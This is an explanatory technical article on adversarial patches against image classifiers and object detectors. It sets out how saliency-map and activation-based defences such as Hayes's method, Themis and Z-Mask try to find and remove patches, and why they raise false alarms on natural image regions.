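# Detecting adversarial patches with saliency maps, and false alarms on natural image regions

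## Adversarial patches, saliency maps and detection errors

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern that fills a small region of an image and makes a computer-vision model give a wrong output. The attacked model, called the victim model, is usually an image classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. One family of defences searches the image for a compact region that scores abnormally high on some measure, such as influence on the output, strength of the network's internal response or pixel contrast, and then covers or repaints that region. However, in an ordinary photograph, a shadow, a woven texture or the photographed object itself can score as high as a patch, and the defence then damages an image that nobody attacked.

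### The attack

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a draft into many different images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the average probability of "toaster". The resulting patch is universal, meaning it works on scenes the attacker has never seen, and anyone can print a copy. A pasted-in photograph of a real toaster, used as a control, fooled the classifiers far less often, so the patch does not work only by looking like a toaster. But it has to cover about a tenth of the image to succeed around 90% of the time.

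An attacker who knows the exact image can use a much smaller patch. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, attacked the Inception v3 classifier with a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299-pixel image, about 2% of the area, placed near a corner to avoid covering the main object. In their first experiment, they computed the square for one image and one position, and allowed pixel values outside the range possible in a real image. It produced the chosen wrong label with at least 90% confidence in most attempts (the paper gives both 79% and 75 out of 100). But shifting the square by a single pixel brought the original label back. They then trained squares over 100 images and random positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done. With pixel values restricted to the normal range, these reusable squares made the target class the top label in 74.1% of trials, though with 90% confidence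 in only 28.3%.

Both attacks follow one formula, given here in the notation of Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the clean image, written as a grid of numbers, and x′ is the attacked image. The grid m has the same size and holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The patch pattern is p, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The first term keeps the original pixels where m is 0, and the patch pixels replace them where m is 1.

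The older and better-studied attack adds faint noise to the entire image: x′ = x + δ, where no entry of δ may exceed a small limit ε in magnitude. If ε is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with the value 0.50 can move only between 0.47 and 0.53, but every pixel may change. A patch attacker leaves 90 or 98% of the image unchanged and can set the remaining pixels to any value. People can see the patch, but many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and Brown and colleagues point out that a passer-by may take the sticker for art. The attacker also doesn't need to break into the camera's data stream. A defence tuned to small changes may not work against a patch, because the changes inside it are large.

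Unlike faint adversarial noise, which covers the whole image, a patch is confined to one location, so a defender can in principle cut it out. Hayes compares this to removing a watermark, for which image-restoration methods already exist.

Attacks on object detectors use the same replacement but often aim to hide an object from the detector. Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, scale a patch to 20% of the box around a person and place it at the centre, where it suppresses the detector's score for that person. More recent work has moved towards patches that stay fixed in a real scene. *AdvScene* (2026) covers targeted misclassification (the attacker picks the wrong label), untargeted misclassification (any wrong label will do) and disappearance from an object detector, and measures how one fixed patch performs as distance, viewing angle and camera pose change. A defender may therefore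 see the same sticker fill a large part of one frame and a few pixels of another.

### Activations, feature maps and saliency maps

Most of these defences protect convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the activation of one neuron. One filter's activations at all positions form a feature map, a grid that keeps the layout of the image.

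A row of pixels running from a dark wall onto a white door might have the values 0 0 0 1 1 1. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, giving 0 0 1 0 0. Over the whole picture, the feature map is black except for a bright line along the edge of the door. If someone tapes a black-and-white checked patch to the wall, a row of pixels across the patch might have the values 0 1 0 1 0 1, which the filter turns into 1 0 1 0 1 if negative results are set to 0. The map then shows a dense bright block at the patch, as it would for a checked shirt hanging there.

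A saliency map estimates how much each region of an image affects the network's final output. An activation measures only how strongly the network responds to a region, not whether that response affects the output. The simplest method, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), is to cover one part of the image at a time, rerun the classifier and record how much the output changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores all pixels at once, using a single backward pass through the network to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score.

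On a clean image, a saliency map mostly marks the object in the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues used such maps to find objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and grew a region from there. They entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where its error rate was 46.4%, although they had never trained it on object positions. This is a problem for a patch detector, because the map highlights a banana even when there is no sticker beside it.

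Writers on patch defences use "saliency" more loosely. Victorica and colleagues, for instance, speak of a saliency threshold whether it applies to an activation or to the entropy of the pixels (a measure of how disordered they are).

### Why a patch should stand out

All these defences assume that a small region able to override everything else in the image must leave an unusually strong and compact trace on a suitable map. Brown and colleagues originally argued that a classifier must name one item in a picture that may hold several, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and a patch succeeds by being "much more salient than objects in the real world". *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which introduced the Themis defence, similarly describes patches as "trivial but extremely biased parts" that overshadow the rest. Hayes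 made the argument testable on a map, observing that saliency forms very dense clusters around a patch, whereas the influential pixels in natural images lie further apart.

Karmon and colleagues disputed the premise early on. They took patched images that had fooled the network and changed pixels across the whole image in small steps, to move the prediction either towards the original class or away from the false one. They recorded where most of the change accumulated. If the patch dominates, the changes should concentrate on it, but they rarely did. For patches with unrestricted pixel values, the most heavily changed window of 42 by 42 pixels overlapped the patch in under 1% of cases. For patches with normal pixel values, the share was also under 1% when they ranked windows by largest single change, and a little over 5% when they ranked them by total change. A window placed at random would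 overlap a corner patch of this size about 2.7% of the time, so most of these figures are below chance.

The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) overstates the result when it treats this experiment as refuting the claim of Brown and colleagues. The experiment shows where in the image it is easiest to restore the correct label on one network, and strengthening the features of a whale can bring back the label "whale" without touching the patch. Hayes later built a detector that used a different kind of map and a different network, and it found many patches made by the LaVAN method. It is safer to conclude that whether a patch stands out depends heavily on the choice of map.

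The premise also includes the unstated assumption that nothing natural stands out in the same way. The evidence for this is weaker. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) state in *SentiNet* that their search for salient regions finds harmless ones along with the patches, and they added a separate test to tell them apart.

### From the map to a repaired image

A complete defence goes through six steps:

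1. Compute a map that gives every pixel, neuron or region a score.
2. Compare the scores with a saliency threshold and keep those above it.
3. Join neighbouring survivors into candidate regions, and drop the specks.
4. Check whether a candidate behaves like a patch.
5. Remove it, by blacking it out or by inpainting (filling the hole with content estimated from the surroundings or from a generative model).
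6. Run the victim model again on the altered image.

Few defences include all six. Hayes skips the check and covers every candidate above a minimum area. Chou and colleagues concentrate on the check and report whether the image is under attack, without repairing it. They paste the suspicious region onto other, clean images and count how often the model gives those images the same label as the original. Themis covers each candidate and checks whether the model's output changes. *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) first decides whether the image contains a patch and inpaints only if it detects one, so images that pass the first test stay unchanged.

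Hayes also ran a version of his defence that received the true location of the patch. A clean image has no patch, so this version leaves it unchanged and does not reduce accuracy. The original defence's loss of accuracy on clean images therefore comes from having to find the patch.

### Kinds of error

The defender cannot see m in the formula and has to estimate it. This estimate is the defence's mask, which should be empty on a clean image. The defence can make four kinds of error, which papers do not always distinguish.

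A false alarm is an image-level error in which the defence reports a clean image as attacked. False positive pixels are pixels that the mask includes although no patch covers them, and they can occur on both clean and attacked images. A missed patch is one that is still in the image when the victim model runs for the last time. A lost prediction is an output that was correct on a clean image and becomes wrong because the defence altered the image.

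Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a dog on a lawn, beside a striped towel that fills 50 by 50 pixels. The towel's stripes score above the threshold, so the defence blacks out the towel, but the dog is untouched and the classifier still outputs "dog". This false alarm produces 2,500 false positive pixels, about 5% of the picture, but measuring only accuracy would miss it because the prediction is still correct. The table compares this case with three others.

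| Image and mask | Final label | False alarm | False positive pixels | Missed patch | Lost prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean; mask covers the towel | dog | yes | 2,500 | no | no |
| Clean; mask covers the dog's head | sheep | yes | the whole mask | no | yes |
| Patch in a corner; mask covers patch and towel | dog | no | 2,500 | no | no |
| Patch in a corner; mask covers only the towel | toaster | no | 2,500 | yes | no |

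In the last row, the defence raised an alarm on an image that did contain a patch, but left the patch in place. A score that counts whole images, as Victorica and colleagues use for detection in *SpaNN*, would still record a success.

The effect of the mask also depends on the victim model. The mask did not change the classifier's label, but it would make an object detector miss a correct box, because a detector has to report the towel as well as the dog. With either model, a person who reviews the picture afterwards sees a black square.

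Published rates for these errors also use different denominators. In *Saliuitl*, Victorica and colleagues count lost predictions only among clean images whose attacked versions fool the undefended model, so their rate may differ from one computed over all clean images. They separately measure the inflicted attack rate, which covers images where the patch failed to fool the model but the defence then produced the wrong output. The rate of missed patches also depends on which images are counted. A patch that fails to change the output does no immediate harm, but it is still evidence of an attempted attack. A detector that raises an alarm only when covering a region changes the output will tend to miss these failed attempts, so its score depends heavily on whether the test set includes them.

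A detector's false alarm rate matters more when attacks are rarer, and Victorica and colleagues expect most images in practice to contain no patch. If one image in 10,000 contains a patch, a detector that catches every patch and wrongly flags 1% of clean images will raise about 100 false alarms for each patch it catches.

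## Finding a patch from the gradients of the prediction

A defence can look for a patch by tracing the victim model's output back to the pixels that support it. If a patch makes the model classify a photograph of a banana as "toaster", the pixels that raise the "toaster" score should lie on the patch. Hayes built a patch defence on this idea in 2018, and SentiNet and the later *Jujutsu* (2021) also begin with a saliency map. These maps are computed from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Of the several versions of this calculation, some blur the position of a patch, and others respond to features that have little to do with the prediction.

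### The input gradient

For each class c, a classifier computes a score S_c(x) from the image x, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of S_c contains one number for every colour value of every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three numbers at each pixel:

M_ij = max over k of |∂S_c / ∂x_ijk|

Here i and j give the row and column, and k stands for red, green or blue. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the "toaster" score by 0.05, the gradient for red is 5. If the gradient is −8 for green and 1 for blue, the map shows 8 at that pixel. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also got clearer maps of ImageNet photographs by ignoring the sign. They suggest this is because a ball gives a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background.

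The map has one value per pixel, so in principle it can trace the outline of a patch exactly, but in practice it is noisy. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a fixed pattern of noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The classifier kept the right label throughout, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. On such a map, a patch can have holes and the background can have bright specks. A few pixels also have much larger gradients than the rest, so a map scaled to its maximum may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile to avoid this. A detector that applies one fixed threshold to scaled maps has the same problem.

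A more basic limitation is that a gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a feature. For example, a score might rise with the strength of a feature until the strength reaches 1, and then stay level. At a strength of 3, the gradient is zero because a small change doesn't affect the score, but deleting the feature would lower the score sharply. Smilkov and colleagues describe such a feature as saturating the score. A patch that saturates the score could be nearly blank on the saliency map.

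### Guided backpropagation

To obtain the gradient, a program works backwards from the output through every layer, a procedure known as backpropagation. What reaches the pixels depends largely on the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), the steps that replace negative sums with zero. In the plain gradient, a ReLU passes the backward signal on if its input in the forward pass was positive, and blocks it otherwise. The deconvolution method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal if that signal is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, applied both rules together and named the result guided backpropagation. If a is the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass, g is the signal arriving from the layer above, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets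 holds and 0 when it does not, the ReLU passes on:

plain gradient: g · 1(a > 0)

guided backpropagation: g · 1(a > 0) · 1(g > 0)

| Forward value a | Backward signal g | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron with a = 3 and g = −4 is active but lowers the score. Guided backpropagation discards its contribution, which the plain gradient includes, so the map shows only evidence for the chosen output. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive. The map therefore has many more zeros than the plain gradient,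 which makes it easier to threshold, and it still has one value per pixel.

However, these clean maps depend less on the prediction than they appear to. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed guided-backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but it was the worst at separating two objects in one picture and tended to fail on uniform backgrounds. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) offers a mathematical explanation, which is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision.

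Other researchers tested the link to the model directly by comparing the maps of a trained network with those of a network whose weights they had randomised. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some saliency methods gave pictures strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks sharp transitions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation failed this kind of test and one that randomised the training data, but passed a revised version of the test, which used images combining several objects or parts of objects. So the map probably carries some information about the model, but a patch full of sharp contrasts may show up brightly on it whether or not the patch affects the label.

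### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad reduces the noise in a gradient map by averaging. Smilkov and colleagues made n copies of the image, added different random noise to each copy, computed a map for each and took the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best reported results on photographs came with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. Every copy needs its own backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient. The map still has one value per pixel, though *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that averaging over nearby images makes it slightly less precise about the original image. For a patch detector, averaging should leave fewer holes inside the patch and fewer specks outside it.

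The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, so they looked through a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. The method helped most on images with a uniform background around the object, where guided backpropagation tends to fail. They also averaged guided-backpropagation maps in the same way and found the results more coherent.

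Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. That layer produces a stack of feature maps A¹, A², and so on. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each feature map matters for the class, by averaging the gradient over all Z positions in it:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

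L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 4, the total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Where the activations are 1 and 4, the total is −2, which the saliency map shows as 0.

Grad-CAM does distinguish between classes. Its "cat" map of the photograph with both animals covers only the cat. But the map is only as fine as the layer it comes from, which in VGG and AlexNet is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A square patch that fills 2% of this image is about 32 pixels wide, so it covers four cells if it lines up with the grid and up to nine if it doesn't. Interpolating the grid to full size adds no detail, so a mask cut from it will tend to miss the edge of the patch by several pixels.

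Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well the Grad-CAM map locates ordinary objects. They kept the area above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With VGG-16, the label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient. The network mislabeled 30.4% of images, so for about 26% of all images the label was right but the box was wrong. For finer detail, they multiplied the stretched map by a guided-backpropagation map, so that the fine lines remain only inside the region Grad-CAM selects.

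### Hayes's defence

Hayes chose guided backpropagation and passed its map through a series of simple image operations:

1. Compute the map for the label that the victim model has just given. On an attacked image this is the wrong label, and on a clean image it is usually the right one.
2. Mark every pixel whose value exceeds a threshold µ.
3. Fill small holes in the marked areas.
4. Join touching pixels into regions, and erase every region whose area is below a second threshold φ.
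5. Fill holes once more, and set all pixels in the surviving regions to black.
6. Run the classifier on the result.

The paper's prose is a better guide to implementing the defence than its pseudocode, which marks the pixels that do not exceed µ and would black out the wrong part of the image. A footnote also swaps the usual names of the two operations that fill the holes.

These operations are usually called dilation, which expands every marked area, and erosion, which then shrinks it again. For example, a row of the thresholded map could be 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0. Dilation with a block two pixels wide also marks the right-hand neighbour of every marked pixel, which gives 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1. Erosion then keeps a marked pixel only if its right-hand neighbour is also marked, which leaves 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0. This fills the hole in the group on the left without enlarging the single pixel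 on the right. Hayes uses a 2 by 2 block and repeats the process n times. Repeating the same pair has no effect after the first round, so n presumably means n dilations followed by n erosions, which would close wider gaps.

The area threshold φ relies on Hayes's argument that influential pixels cluster densely in a patch but not in a natural image. In nearly all the ImageNet samples he looked at, the most influential parts formed thin but continuous regions. Suppose two maps each have 1,000 marked pixels, which fill a solid square in one and form 20 separate lines of 50 pixels in the other. With φ set to 300, the defence blacks out the square and leaves the other image unchanged, whereas a simple count of marked pixels would be the same for both.

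The argument is weaker for natural images with dense detail. If thin lines run only a pixel or two apart, as they might in fur or woven cloth, the hole-filling step can merge them into one large region. Hayes doesn't report region sizes for clean and attacked images, so his paper doesn't show how much the sizes overlap.

### How recovery falls with patch size

Hayes tested the defence on VGG-19 with 400 random photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. He used two attacks, the LaVAN method of Karmon and colleagues and the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues. He ran LaVAN both with a randomly chosen target label and without a target. Both attacks were prepared against the undefended network, and an attacker who planned for the defence did much better. For targeted attacks, he continued the optimisation until the network gave the wrong label with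 either 90% or 99% confidence. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the defence restored. For the last row, Hayes gave the defence the true position of the patch.

| Attack on VGG-19 | Patch covers 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, untargeted | 63.0 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 13.6 |
| LaVAN, targeted, 90% confidence | 98.0 | 93.4 | 67.2 | 15.3 |
| LaVAN, targeted, 99% confidence | 93.5 | 88.4 | 63.9 | 12.9 |
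| Toaster patch, 90% confidence | 95.9 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 9.0 |
| Toaster patch, 99% confidence | 95.7 | 88.1 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| LaVAN, targeted, 90% confidence, position given | 99.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 68.5 |

Recovery falls steeply as the patch gets larger, and only part of the fall is due to the patch hiding the object. With a quarter of the image covered, Hayes restored 68.5% of images when he supplied the patch's position and 15.3% when the defence had to find it. With 5% covered, both versions restored 93.4%. The versions also differed in how they removed the patch. Hayes filled patches of known position with colours from their surroundings and blacked out the others, and a large black area may itself upset a classifier. The map may also mark only parts of a large patch, leaving enough to fool the network, and Hayes doesn't separate these effects.

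The defence also worked best against the patch sizes that succeeded least often without it. On the undefended network, the toaster patch optimised to 90% confidence succeeded on 55.1% of images when it covered 2% of the area, and on all of them when it covered 25%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one VGG-era network and from attacks that were not designed to evade a saliency map. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) lists later defences that find patches by other means, such as entropy, a trained segmentation network or a diffusion model.

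### Why weak attacks were harder to remove

The untargeted attack does the least to the image. It pushes the classifier towards its second choice and stops as soon as the label changes, when the new label is barely ahead of the old one. But Hayes's defence restored only 63.0% of these images at a patch size of 2%, compared with 98.0% for the targeted attack at 90% confidence. The difference comes from finding the patch, because when Hayes supplied its position, he restored 99.0% of the untargeted cases and 99.2% of the targeted ones.

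Hayes attributes this to the defence's reliance on strong gradient signals. A patch that only just changes the prediction needs to add only a little to the winning score, so fewer of its pixels may exceed µ and the marked region may stay smaller than φ. The choice of label probably also makes detection harder. If a photograph of one dog breed is labelled as a similar breed, the dog's own ears and fur also support the wrong label, and the map will highlight them along with the patch.

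Recovery did not always improve as the attack got stronger. For LaVAN, the defence restored slightly fewer images at 99% confidence than at 90%, for every patch size. For the toaster patch, recovery was better at the higher confidence when the patch size was 5%, but worse at the other sizes.

This limits the defence's use as an alarm. The map tends to reveal a patch that forces one particular label, but an attacker who only wants the system to be wrong can stop early and often go unnoticed.

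### Whether the patch dominates the map

Brown and colleagues believed the attack works because a patch is more salient than real objects, but their experiments measured how often the patch succeeded, not where it appeared on a saliency map. Karmon and colleagues did examine maps and found that the most heavily changed window rarely overlapped the patch. In one image, a patch made the network label a killer whale "baseball". When they adjusted the pixels step by step to restore the label "killer whale", many of the changes fell inside the patch, but many others accentuated the whale's body. In another image, the network labelled a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence. The changes that restored the correct label were concentrated on the car's front and surroundings, with almost none on the patch.

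Karmon and colleagues also ran the procedure just to lower the "iPod" score, which is much closer to what Hayes's map measures. Again, hardly any of the changes fell inside the patch.

Yet the patch causes the error, because removing it restores the label. On Inception v3, the network that Karmon and colleagues used, Hayes restored the labels of 97.8% of the images with targeted 2% LaVAN patches at 90% confidence when he supplied the patch's position. Saturation could reconcile the two findings. If the patch supplies far more evidence for "iPod" than the prediction requires, small changes to the patch have little effect, so the gradient there is low, but removing it has a large effect. Karmon and colleagues ran their saliency test on patches that work across images and positions, and such patches may well tolerate small changes to their pixels. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it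 is right, a patch can control the prediction without standing out on a gradient map.

Hayes's high recovery rates for small targeted patches support the premise, but less firmly than they seem to. Guided backpropagation behaves partly like an edge detector, so a patch with busy, high-contrast pixels might form a dense block on the map even if it had no effect on the prediction. The lower recovery for untargeted attacks appears to contradict this, because an edge detector's output does not depend on the classifier's confidence. But LaVAN starts from a blank square and changes it step by step, so an attack that stops early may also leave a fainter pattern. Hayes's experiments do not include a control that could separate the two explanations, such as pasting in an equally busy square that leaves the label unchanged and checking whether it shows up as strongly.

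More recent attackers try to make patches that don't stand out. Dutta and Zhang compute a patch for each image in two stages. They first look for a position that scores high on the Grad-CAM map for the correct class and has texture busy enough to hide changes from people. They then gradually alter the original pixels there to move the prediction towards the target label, keeping each pixel's base colour and penalising changes that a person would notice. They report that several defences fail against these patches. The method needs full access to the model and the exact image, so it is a more immediate threat to systems that receive digital files than to cameras that capture printed stickers.

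## Finding a patch from unusually strong activations

Computing a gradient map requires a backward pass through the network, and the map can be nearly blank where a patch has saturated the score. Some defences avoid both problems by using the activations that the victim model already computes. They look for regions where many neighbouring neurons respond strongly, whether or not those responses affect the output.

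### Why a patch should cause strong activations

Many classifiers average the evidence from all positions in their last feature map, so a patch that affects only a few positions needs unusually strong activations there to change the prediction. Suppose the map has 49 positions and a patch affects four of them, while each of the other 45 contributes 3 points to "banana". To change the prediction to "toaster", the patch has to contribute more than 135 points, or about 34 at each of its four positions. *PatchGuard* (2020) relies on this effect and uses networks in which each neuron depends on only a small part of the image, which limits how many positions a patch can affect. In an ordinary network, a deep neuron depends on much of the image, so a patch can influence many positions slightly, which weakens the argument.

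Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that universal patches usually lead to deep feature vectors with very large norms. A feature vector lists the activations of all feature maps at one position, and its norm is its length. For example, the vector (6, 8) has the norm √(36 + 64) = 10.

Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, offers a related derivation for segmentation models, which label every pixel. Let h be the feature vector for one pixel of the clean image, and ĥ the change that the patch causes. The model scores each class by multiplying h + ĥ by that class's weight vector. If W̄ is the target class's weight vector minus the correct one's, the target beats the correct class when W̄ · (h + ĥ) > 0. Rossolini assumes that a universal patch pushes the features almost exactly in the direction of W̄, since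 it has to work on many images. The condition then becomes:

‖ĥ‖ > α‖h‖, where α = −cos(h, W̄)

For a pixel that the model classified confidently, α is close to 1, so the change must be about as large as the original vector. Rossolini concludes that the attacked vector h + ĥ must be unusually large too, but this doesn't follow. If h has length 10 and points directly away from W̄, a change of length 12 flips the label and leaves a vector of length 2. A change of length 20 makes the model as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one, and the attacked vector's length is again 10. The attacked vector becomes unusually large only if the patch pushes well beyond that point. Universal patches may have to push that far to work reliably, but a patch made for one image may not.

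In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) make a different case for looking in the first layers. They reason that a patch's effect would fade on its way through the network unless it started with strong responses. But strength alone cannot identify a patch in the first layer. A first-layer neuron reaches its maximum activation when the pixels are fully bright under its positive weights and black under its negative ones, and a sharp natural edge can do this if it matches the filter. A patch differs, if at all, in that it produces many strong responses close together, because the attacker chooses every pixel in it.

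Han and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using a clustering algorithm to group the 200 most strongly activated neurons in the first layer. In about 75% of patched images, these neurons formed a single cluster, and in 99% they formed no more than two. In more than 75% of clean images, they formed more than three. The difference is large, but in up to a quarter of clean images the neurons also formed only a few clusters.

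### From a neuron back to pixels

The pixels that can affect a neuron make up its receptive field. To find them, a defence works back one layer at a time. If a filter is k positions wide and moves s positions at each step, and the layer adds p blank positions at the border, the neuron in column u depends on these columns of the previous layer:

u·s − p to u·s − p + k − 1

The same rule applies to rows. ResNet-50, a common classifier, starts with filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time, with 3 blank pixels at the border. A neuron in column 40 of this first layer therefore depends on pixel columns 77 to 83. The next layer uses windows 3 positions wide, with s = 2 and p = 1. A neuron in its column 20 depends on columns 39 to 41 of the first layer, which in turn depend on pixel columns 75 to 85.

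In the first layer, a patch 32 pixels wide touches the receptive fields of 19 neurons in each row it crosses, and fills 13 of those fields. This is enough to trace the patch's outline to within a few pixels. In the last layers, the receptive field is wider than the image, but Rossolini cites earlier work which found that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the field's centre, roughly along a bell curve.

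### Themis: a dense window in the first layer

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* turns the clustering result into a search for candidate regions:

1. Take the first layer's feature map and find its maximum.
2. Mark every neuron whose activation is greater than β times the maximum, with β = 0.75.
3. Slide a window the size of the largest expected patch over the map, one position at a time, and keep it if the share of marked neurons is greater than θ = 0.85.
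4. Where kept windows overlap by more than 30%, treat them as one candidate and keep the central one.

The grid below shows the search on a small invented feature map, with activations on the left and marks on the right. The maximum activation is 20, so the threshold is 15.

```
 2   3   1   4   2  16        0  0  0  0  0  1
 1  17  18  16   3   2        0  1  1  1  0  0
 4  19  20  17   2   1        0  1  1  1  0  0
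 2  16   9  18   5   3        0  1  0  1  0  0
 3   2   4   1   6   2        0  0  0  0  0  0
 1   3   2  16   4   2        0  0  0  1  0  0
```

A 3 by 3 window over rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4 contains 8 marks out of 9 (89%), so Themis keeps it. Moving the window one column to the right replaces a column of three marks with an empty one, leaving 5 marks (56%). No other position passes, and the isolated strong neurons in the corner and the bottom row have no effect.

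However, the threshold depends on the single largest activation. If the activation in the top right corner were 30 instead of 16, the threshold would rise to 22.5 and no neurons on the patch would be marked. In a clean image, some neurons always exceed 75% of the maximum, however weak the activations are, so the image avoids becoming a candidate only if those neurons are not dense enough.

As Victorica and colleagues point out in *Saliuitl*, Themis assumes that the image contains one patch and that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. The search can return several candidates, but the later check covers them one at a time, looking for a single region that controls the output. If either of two patches is enough to fool the model, covering only one does not change the output.

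The size limit causes problems for patches both larger and smaller than the window. A patch much larger than the window produces many overlapping windows, and after merging, the central one may cover only the middle of the patch. A smaller patch cannot fill the window, so in the example, a patch that activates a 2 by 2 block of neurons scores at most 4 out of 9. In general, a square patch must be about 92% as wide as the window to fill 85% of it. Yet the researchers tested patches from 33 to 130 pixels wide, and the smallest would fill only about 6% of a window built for the largest.

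Either the window size changed with the patch size in these tests, or θ means something else. The paper requires the marked neurons to exceed a share θ "of the total neurons", which might mean that one window must contain 85% of all the marks in the map. The grid above would fail that test, since the window holds 8 of 10 marks. Victorica and colleagues read θ as a share of the window. Anyone who reimplements Themis first has to decide which meaning to use.

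Themis performed well in the reported tests against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The researchers put patches on objects that the model had detected correctly in four image collections. The patches reduced the detection rate to between 6.8% and 22.8%, and Themis raised it to between 85.8% and 96.2%. It located the patches less exactly. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the region it found included only half of the patch on average, but the detection rate still rose from 22.8% to 91.4%. This suggests that many patches stop working when they are partly covered.

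### Comparing activations with clean images

Themis compares a neuron with the strongest one in the same image. A defence can instead compare it with what the same feature map normally produces. If a feature map has mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images, an activation a has the Z-score:

z = (a − μ) / σ

In a feature map with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, an activation of 4 has a Z-score of 4, which is highly unusual. An activation of 12 in a map with μ = 10 and σ = 5 has a Z-score of only 0.4, but Themis would rank it above the 4.

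Rossolini's *Fast Patch Detection Algorithm* reduces this comparison to one number per image. At each position in one late layer, it takes the largest absolute activation of any feature map and normalises it with statistics from clean images. It then adds up the values that exceed the 99.9th percentile for clean images. With the segmentation network BiSeNet as the victim model, a suitable threshold on this sum separated all the clean Cityscapes street scenes from those with digital patches.

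A printed patch was harder to detect because it activated the network less strongly, so Rossolini lowered the threshold until it flagged 1% of the clean images used for calibration. The algorithm then flagged two of five video frames showing the printed patch. It missed the other three, in which the patch changed the labels of fewer than 15% of the pixels outside it. At least in this short test, stronger attacks came with stronger activations.

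### Z-Mask

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, use Z-scores to locate the patch as well. Their defence, Z-Mask, works as follows:

1. Compute Z-scores in several layers, using means and standard deviations from 500 clean images.
2. Average the scores over large windows and then over smaller ones, multiplying each result by the previous one after scaling it.
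3. Combine the feature maps of each layer into a heat map. Merge the heat maps from shallow layers into one map, H_S, and those from a set that may include deeper layers into another, H_D, by taking the largest value at each position.
4. Pass H_D through a soft threshold, multiply the result by H_S, and pass the product through a second soft threshold. This gives a provisional mask M̃ with values between 0 and 1.
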